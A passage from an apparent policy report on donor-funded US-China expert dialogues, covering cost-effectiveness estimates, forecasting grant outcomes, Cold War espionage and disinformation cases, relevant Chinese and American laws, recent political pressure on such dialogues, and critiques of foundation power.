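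The arithmetic is sound, but it can also be used to defend grants that never work, because a programme with no chance of a hit would have the same record of no successes. Donors who use the argument need another reason to think hits are possible, and in practice they rely on history. The hits must also be large enough to make up for the misses. MacArthur spent about $590 million on nuclear security over four decades, including the Big Bet and its final grants. To justify that sum by pointing to Nunn-Lugar, the foundation can count only its own share of what the law changed.

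### The cost of saving a life

A donor can still try to estimate what a dialogue is worth. Suppose one costs $2 million over ten years and lowers the chance of a war that would kill 10 million people by one in 100,000. On average, it would save 100 lives (10 million ÷ 100,000) at $20,000 each. If it lowers the chance by only one in a million, it would save 10 lives at $200,000 each.

Dialogues can also make matters worse. Suppose a dialogue has a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in 100,000 and a 30 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then 70 − 30, or 40 lives saved, at $50,000 each. If the chance of harm is 50 percent, the expected benefit is zero, and above 50 percent the dialogue does more harm than good on average. The table shows the cost per life saved under other assumptions.

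| Change in the chance of war | Certain to help | 30% chance of equal harm | 45% chance of equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for several thousand dollars. Under the table's range of plausible assumptions, the dialogue could therefore be more cost-effective than almost any other charity or hundreds of times less cost-effective than the best.

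No study could narrow the range. If the chance of such a war is about 4 percent a decade, the middle row describes a drop to 3.999 percent. Detecting that change would take about 60 billion years of observation with the dialogue and another 60 billion without it.

The death toll is also a guess, but probably a less important one. The podcaster Jordan Schneider and a co-author, arguing for more research on China, estimated the harm from three kinds of US-China war. Their average, weighted by likelihood, was 527 million lost life-years, including the effects of injury, famine and poverty. Their table gives a long but limited war a weight of 25 percent, which makes the weights add up to only 95 percent. Their text gives it 30 percent, and using that figure would raise the average by 11 percent. Moving down one row in the cost table changes the answer tenfold, so a donor's estimate depends much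 more on how the dialogue affects the chance of war than on the exact number of deaths.

### What to write down before the money is spent

Donors can improve their judgement by testing it on events more common than wars. Before a dialogue begins, its organiser could list the offices it expects to brief, what it hopes each will do, and by when. The donor could add its estimate of how likely each result is with and without the grant, the signs of harm it would watch for, and the point at which it would stop funding the work. An outsider could keep the document sealed if publishing it would endanger the talks.

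A donor that makes enough grants can test such forecasts. Suppose it estimates that each of 20 dialogues has a 25 percent chance of getting a government to adopt one of the dialogue's proposals. It should then expect about five to succeed. If the forecasts were right and the results independent, the chance of one success or none would be only about 2 percent, so a donor with that record should conclude that it was too optimistic. This test would not show whether the grants caused the successes. To find that out, an evaluator would have to ask officials where each proposal came from, and few officials in Beijing would be free to answer.

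ORS Impact was wary of judging policy work against fixed targets, because circumstances change and good grantees change their plans in response. It recommended targets that a grantee could reach within a normal grant of one to three years, along with regular discussion of what had changed. A donor can follow that advice and still keep the original forecasts and date every revision, so that nobody can redefine the goal after seeing the result. Grantees would also have less reason to hide failures if the person who collected their reports did not decide on their next grant.

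Donors could also learn from the projects they turn down. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers could follow applicants who narrowly missed a grant, much as Ganguli did with Soviet scientists, and count how many found other money or influenced policy anyway. The twelve winners so far are too few for a firm comparison, but later rounds could add more.

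## Evidence of harm and political limits

A dialogue can cause harm as well as fail. A government can send agents to it or use it to spread lies, and participants can come under investigation at home. A donor can also undo its own work by paying for measures that the other side sees as hostile. Archives, court verdicts and confessions have established a few such harms. Many others are only suspected, often by people who oppose contact with the rival anyway.

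### Soviet and East German influence on peace groups

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union wanted to stop NATO from stationing new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Founders Pledge, citing Thomas Rid's history *Active Measures*, considers it well established that the KGB and its East German counterpart, the Stasi, funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them. According to Süß and Selvage's *Cooperation between the East German Ministry for State Security and the KGB*, the two services worked closely together until the Stasi's last days.

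One of the groups, Generals for Peace, consisted of retired NATO officers who opposed the missiles. Like today's dialogues, it drew its influence from its members' former rank. A 1984 newspaper report on Julian Lewis's website, *NATO ex-generals nuclear campaign Kremlin ploy*, traces the group to Gerhard Kade, a West German academic who had interviewed eight such officers for a book. A communist publisher in Cologne released the book in June 1981, and the eight officers founded the group soon afterwards. Kade ran its office in West Berlin until 1983.

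Lewis, later a Conservative member of the British parliament, was a political opponent of the group, and a link to a communist publisher proves little. Stronger evidence came after the Cold War, when former officers of the Stasi's disinformation department said their service had helped create and fund the group through Kade. They may have exaggerated their importance, but their account was firsthand.

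That doesn't make the officers liars or agents. Das Blättchen (2026), a German magazine, still praises them for putting peace above the traditional interests of their profession. Both accounts can be true, because a secret sponsor can choose people who already agree with it and give them a platform. Lewis's site also criticizes the group for repeating the Soviet line on the missiles. That overlap is weak evidence of control, since millions of West Europeans with no Soviet contacts opposed the missiles too.

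The campaign failed in its main aim, because NATO began to deploy the missiles in late 1983. The Dutch peace movement was useful to East Germany against NATO, but it also became a threat inside East Germany, because its activists had been making contact with churches and independent peace groups there. In *Stasi Operations in the Netherlands, 1979–89*, Beatrice de Graaf found most of the Stasi's detailed analyses of the movement in the files of the department that dealt with domestic opposition.

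American campaigners faced similar accusations. In *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, Barron used the testimony of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1979, to argue that Moscow was steering Western peace campaigns. The FBI investigated and reported in 1983 that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the American nuclear freeze movement but did not control it.

Suspicion that a group serves a rival state can reduce its influence even when the suspicion is mistaken. According to Founders Pledge, a Reagan administration official described Pugwash as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". An official who believed that had little reason to listen to Pugwash scientists, even when their advice was good.

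### A false story about anthrax

In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, which would have meant that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty against biological weapons. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In April 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and gave American scientists the same explanation, including at the National Academy of Sciences. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist active in Pugwash, helped arrange the visit and found their account plausible.

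After the Soviet collapse, Meselson led the team that proved the story false. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site, a result it published in *Science* in 1994. Sincere experts on one side had thus given a false claim credibility for several years, on the kind of danger that donors want dialogues to reduce. The harm was probably limited, because many American officials never believed the story.

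Governments can spread false claims without a dialogue. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* describes how the KGB and the Stasi spread disinformation about AIDS in the 1980s as part of a psychological warfare campaign. Cancelling every scientific exchange would not have stopped that campaign.

No similar case from today's US-China dialogues has become public. The disputed war scare of 2020 is the closest, but nobody has shown that the Chinese scholars were lying. AI may offer more opportunities for deception, because outsiders find it harder to check software than to count missiles. Founders Pledge cites a warning by the engineer Missy Cummings that exaggerated claims about AI could lead other countries to spend heavily trying to copy abilities that nobody has.

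Founders Pledge recommends that organisers demand evidence for important claims, debrief participants after each meeting and compare what different dialogues have heard. Comparing accounts helps only if the sources are independent. Suppose Chinese experts mention a claim in 80 percent of dialogues if it is true and in 40 percent if it is false. An analyst who starts at 50 percent and hears the claim in three independent dialogues should become about 89 percent confident. If one ministry told all three delegations what to say, the three reports count as one, and the analyst should be only 67 percent confident. The Soviet doctors also told a consistent story, and only an investigation on the ground showed that it was false.

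### Intelligence officers at the table

An anonymous source told Founders Pledge that some US-China dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. This is some evidence that spies attend, but it doesn't show that they have learned anything harmful.

Chinese intelligence has used think tanks as cover. In 2018 an American jury convicted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, of conspiring to pass defence secrets to China. His Chinese contact had claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a real think tank. Mallory met him through a recruiter rather than a dialogue, but a participant in a dialogue could later be approached in a similar way.

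In a newer, still unproven case, the Justice Department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) announced on 1 December that a grand jury had charged a Chinese citizen with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal agents. CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S.* reports that she allegedly made repeated trips under the cover of working for a Beijing think tank. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese national charged with acting as unregistered foreign agent in US* reports that the Ministry of State Security allegedly directed her from 2022 to September 2026. Even a conviction would not show that spies had compromised any donor-funded dialogue, but it could make officials warier of all visitors from Chinese think tanks.

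Defenders of dialogues reply that both sides expect participants to report home, and that this can help. A former American official who took part in a dialogue funded by Founders Pledge told DefenseScoop that he assumed somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. "We actually want to impart information," he said, adding that an intelligence report would get it to Beijing faster.

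A Cold War example supports him. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, who had attended several Pugwash meetings, went to Prague and met Antonín Šnejdárek, a Pugwash participant with ties to Czech intelligence. Šnejdárek told him that Soviet leaders worried about a reconciliation between the United States and China. This was valuable to Kissinger, who helped bring about such a reconciliation a few years later, although Founders Pledge doubts that he needed Pugwash to come up with the idea.

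The United States collects information too. Former American officials told Chow that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument to make to a sceptical senator, but it also gives Chinese security officials, who can read it too, a reason to keep their best-informed scientists at home.

The defence works best for messages that a participant means the other government to hear. It does not cover an unguarded remark about a secret programme, or personal details that could help a spy recruit someone. Organisers can warn participants beforehand and put some subjects off limits, as Founders Pledge advises, but a debriefing can't undo a disclosure. Chinese participants may run the greater risk. An American who criticises his government in conversation has little to fear from the FBI, while a Chinese scientist who does so may be overheard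 by someone from state security.

### Chinese and American law

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations, which took effect on 1 January 2017, put the police in charge of them. A foreign group that wants an office must find a Chinese state body willing to supervise it and then register with the police. A temporary project needs a Chinese partner, which files the plans. The law forbids political activities without defining them clearly. It also bars Chinese organisations from taking money for activities from foreign groups that have neither registered nor filed. Academic exchanges between universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules, which gives some dialogues an easier route.

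American donors therefore usually pay an American organiser and leave the Chinese side to fund its own institutions. Holding meetings in a third country, such as Thailand, can avoid some of the rules on activities inside China, but Chinese participants still need permission to go.

Michael Kovrig's case shows how China's 2017 law on foreign NGOs can add to the danger for people who work to prevent conflict. Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, worked for the International Crisis Group, which studies wars and how to avoid them. Chinese security officers detained him in December 2018, days after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei. A foreign ministry spokesman said that Kovrig's employer had not registered in China, so his work there could have broken the law. Prosecutors later accused him of spying, which he denied. China released him after 1,019 days, when the Huawei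 executive went home. The timing suggests that he was a hostage in a dispute between governments and that the complaint about registration was a pretext.

The best-known American restriction, the Logan Act of 1799, makes it a crime for a citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have charged only two people, in 1803 and 1852, and convicted neither. Politicians mostly use the act as a threat. In 2019 President Donald Trump said that John Kerry, the former secretary of state who had negotiated the Iran deal, should be prosecuted for his contacts with Iranians. Founders Pledge advises organisers to make clear that they don't speak for the government and to keep it informed.

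The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is a more practical concern. It requires people who do political work in the United States at the direction or request of a foreign interest to register and report their activities. Its exemption for academic work doesn't cover political advocacy. An organiser can probably tell congressional aides what Chinese experts think without registering, but may have to register if they lobby for a policy because those experts asked for it.

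### American pressure since 2024

Congressional pressure has ended some academic partnerships with China. Georgia Tech announced in September 2024 that it would leave its joint institute with Tianjin University, and the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in January 2025. Both had received inquiries from the House committee on competition with China. The US government has also put Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan University on a national security list, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*.

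The House Select Committee on China has since turned to nonprofits that arrange contacts with China. Its *Select Committee Investigates Heartland China Association* (2026) announces a letter to a group that takes American state and local officials to China and holds meetings on farming and business. The chairman, John Moolenaar, demanded five years of records and told the group to cut ties to organisations he linked to Communist Party influence work. He did not claim to have proved that Beijing directed the group, and no effect on its programmes has been reported.

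One of the partners he named, the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries, also supervises foreign organisations under the 2017 law. A foundation can therefore face suspicion in Washington for a relationship that Chinese law requires.

*Congressional Investigations*, a tracker run by the nonprofit-law centre ICNL, also lists an April 2026 letter in which two House committees asked the tax authorities about nonprofits with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Nomani and Mizell (2026) report in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that the committees' chairmen wrote to the tax authorities again in September about groups that oppose AI data centres. Losing its tax exemption could cripple a nonprofit, so even an inquiry may frighten its donors.

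The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a major donor to dialogues, has come under attack too. A group called Americans for Public Trust accused it of a "dangerous partnership with Communist China" (Stoll, 2026, *Rockefeller Brothers Fund Sent Nearly $32 Million to China-Based Nonprofits, Watchdog Finds*). The accusation appeared in a conservative newspaper as part of a wider attack on the Rockefeller family's climate philanthropy. The fund also paid for the unofficial talks with Iranians, so a campaign provoked by its climate grants could make its trustees more cautious about dialogues.

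AI safety talks have themselves come under political attack. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, to a panel at the US Capitol on the dangers of AI. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign". The institute campaigns for more American computing infrastructure, and Sanders had just proposed a halt to new data centres.

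The institute correctly notes that Xue advises China's State Council. But such a position also makes an expert useful in a dialogue, since he can reach his government. The institute offers no evidence that Beijing told either man what to say. It also admits that no organisation in the pro-Chinese network at the centre of its report has lost its tax exemption or faced charges under the foreign agents law.

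No foundation appears to have announced that it cancelled a US-China dialogue because of such pressure, but this is weak reassurance because a donor that quietly decides not to make a grant leaves no record. The effect on travel is easier to see. *U.S. Visa Vetting Policy Threatens Academic Exchanges* (Qi, 2026), an article in a Chinese official newspaper, says American border officers at Seattle turned back about 20 Chinese scholars with valid visas. China then advised its citizens to avoid the airport. The Epoch Times (2026), a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, reported in October that the United States had suspended short professional visits from China because Chinese authorities were harassing applicants.

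China has also restricted contact in ways that more money would not have overcome. *Beijing has impeded efforts to increase academic exchanges* (The Star, 2024) reports American officials' complaint that China was obstructing these exchanges. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting group of advisers to Congress in July 2026, as Washington accused the Chinese company Moonshot of misusing an American firm's AI models.

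Dialogues can also lose an organiser because of domestic politics unrelated to China. In spring 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of the staff of the US Institute of Peace, which had run its own unofficial dialogues, as part of a drive to shrink the government. The institute depended on Congress for money, so the dismissals are one argument for private funding.

### Donors who fund both cooperation and competition

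On the same page, Founders Pledge lists as achievements both restarting the US-China nuclear dialogue and supporting a Berkeley laboratory that published the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI companies evade American controls on advanced chips. It also says its dialogue among American, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese experts covers export controls as well as shared dangers. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and could easily see these meetings as planning to contain China.

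A much larger example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, launched in 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years. The full grant was more than ten times the highest estimate of annual philanthropic spending on US-linked dialogues. CSET's researchers studied how the United States and its allies could restrict China's access to advanced chips. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, and one of its chip specialists, Saif Khan, later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In October 2022 the administration imposed broad controls on chip exports to China.

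The links between the grant and the White House are well documented, but the grant's effect on the decision to impose the controls is not. The Pentagon, members of Congress and a national commission on AI were also worried about Chinese access to chips. CSET probably made the controls better informed and may have hastened them. In 2023 *Politico* reported on a wider network of AI advisers in Washington supported by Open Philanthropy. Critics said the network gave distant catastrophes priority over present harms and could benefit leading AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in one of these companies, Anthropic. Supporters replied that the government badly needed technical experts and that the advisers made their own judgements.

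A donor can reasonably support both kinds of work. It may believe that China should not get chips for advanced weapons and also that both countries need to prevent accidents. Research on smuggled chips could help cooperation, because inspectors would need to know where chips are before they could verify a limit on AI. CSET itself published a paper in 2019 on how the great powers could cooperate on AI safety.

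One objection is that Chinese participants must judge a donor's intentions from all its grants. Founders Pledge acknowledges that a Western donor's earlier grants for security work can make its projects in China look like influence operations.

The stag hunt used earlier to explain the security dilemma shows how both arguments could be right. In that game, mutual restraint was worth 4, and a state that thought its rival was 60 percent likely to show restraint chose to arm. Suppose export controls cut the value of arming alone from 3 to 2, the same as when both arm. Arming is then worth 2 whatever the rival does, while restraint is worth 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, so the state holds back. But if the controls also convince the state that its rival is hostile, and its estimate falls to 45 percent, restraint is worth only 1.8 and the state arms.

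There is no documented case of a Chinese expert leaving a dialogue because of its donor's other grants, so the damage to trust is only suspected. A donor could still reduce the risk by telling both delegations what else it funds. The delegations can already find most of this online, and would probably rather hear it from the organiser.

### Who pays and who gets invited

American donors pay for most of the dialogues whose funding is known, which raises the question of whether China should see them as an American influence campaign. Washington has treated Chinese money that way. In December 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo ended five exchange programmes, including trips to China for congressional staff, as part of an effort to counter covert Chinese influence, according to The Washington Times (2020).

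The comparison is imperfect, because American foundations are independent of their government, while the party-state controls much of China's diplomacy with private groups. But a suspicious official in Beijing may not accept this distinction, particularly when American participants brief the Pentagon before they leave.

Founders Pledge suggests using donors from neutral countries, or coalitions of donors, and asking the other side what it thinks of a problem instead of telling it what to do. Pugwash's organisers broke with Cyrus Eaton over a similar concern, that he looked too friendly to Moscow. But a Swedish or Swiss donor may reassure Beijing and still alarm Congress, because even neutral countries' money is now politically contentious in the United States. *Watchdog Sounds Alarm On The Left's Massive Foreign Money Pipeline* (Kapper, 2026) describes a campaign by Americans for Public Trust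 against foreign money in groups that influence American policy.

Splitting the cost between the two sides would help more, since each government would see its own people paying for the meeting. It would also give the Chinese side more say over the agenda and guest list. A donor who wants to discuss catastrophic risks from AI might then have to spend half the meeting on chip controls, but would at least learn what the Chinese participants care about.

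Donors also influence whose opinions reach governments. Founders Pledge warns that a dialogue can give one group of experts more prominence than the rest of their profession. An AI dialogue might consist mainly of scientists who fear a loss of human control, because those are the ones its donors know. Military officers, company engineers and researchers who think the danger is exaggerated would then have less influence on the result. Chinese experts usually need official approval to attend, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion.

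Most countries are not represented at these meetings. Founders Pledge argues that a smaller meeting is more likely to reach agreement, and that other countries tend to follow the most powerful states. These are practical reasons to invite only Americans and Chinese, but people in Indonesia or Brazil would also suffer from an engineered pandemic, and their governments may resent rules they had no part in making.

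### The power of foundations

The political scientist Inderjeet Parmar makes a broader criticism in *Foundations of the American Century* (2012). He studied the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations and concluded that their claim to stand above politics was false. In his account, they built networks of scholars and officials who helped the United States to dominate other countries. Their programmes often did little to reduce poverty, but the networks lasted. Defenders of dialogues, such as Dalia Dassa Kaye, often count a lasting network as a success. Parmar's argument suggests that this depends on whose interests the network serves.

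His evidence is strongest on how close the foundations were to the American government. That closeness doesn't mean every project they funded served American power at others' expense. Carnegie's network helped produce the Nunn-Lugar programme, which suited the United States but also answered a Soviet request for help.

The philosopher Rob Reich is concerned with democracy at home, and in *Just Giving* (2018) he describes a large foundation as private power that voters can't remove, customers can't abandon and taxpayers subsidise. If a donor taxed at 35 percent gives $200,000 for a dialogue and deducts it, the Treasury loses $70,000. The public therefore pays part of the cost but has no say in the dialogue's subject or participants. When the MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field, withdrawing nearly a third of the field's private funding, its board answered to nobody outside the foundation.

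Reich also defends foundations on the grounds that they can pay for long and risky experiments because they needn't win elections or make a profit. Governments can then adopt the experiments that work. The seismic stations in Kazakhstan fit this description well, since Congress later took over their cost.

This defence is more convincing for projects that end in a public decision. Senators debated and voted on Nunn-Lugar, and could have rejected it. A confidential dialogue may influence an official without any vote, and voters may never learn that it took place. The dispute over Ploughshares' grants to promote the Iran deal worsened because a broadcaster had not disclosed its funding from Ploughshares.

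Dialogues need some secrecy, but a donor can keep participants' remarks confidential and still publish its own name, the amount it gave, the organiser and how participants were chosen. Founders Pledge and Carnegie already publish most grants of this kind. However, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers has an anonymous member, and neither American taxpayers nor a Chinese delegation can find out what else that donor funds.
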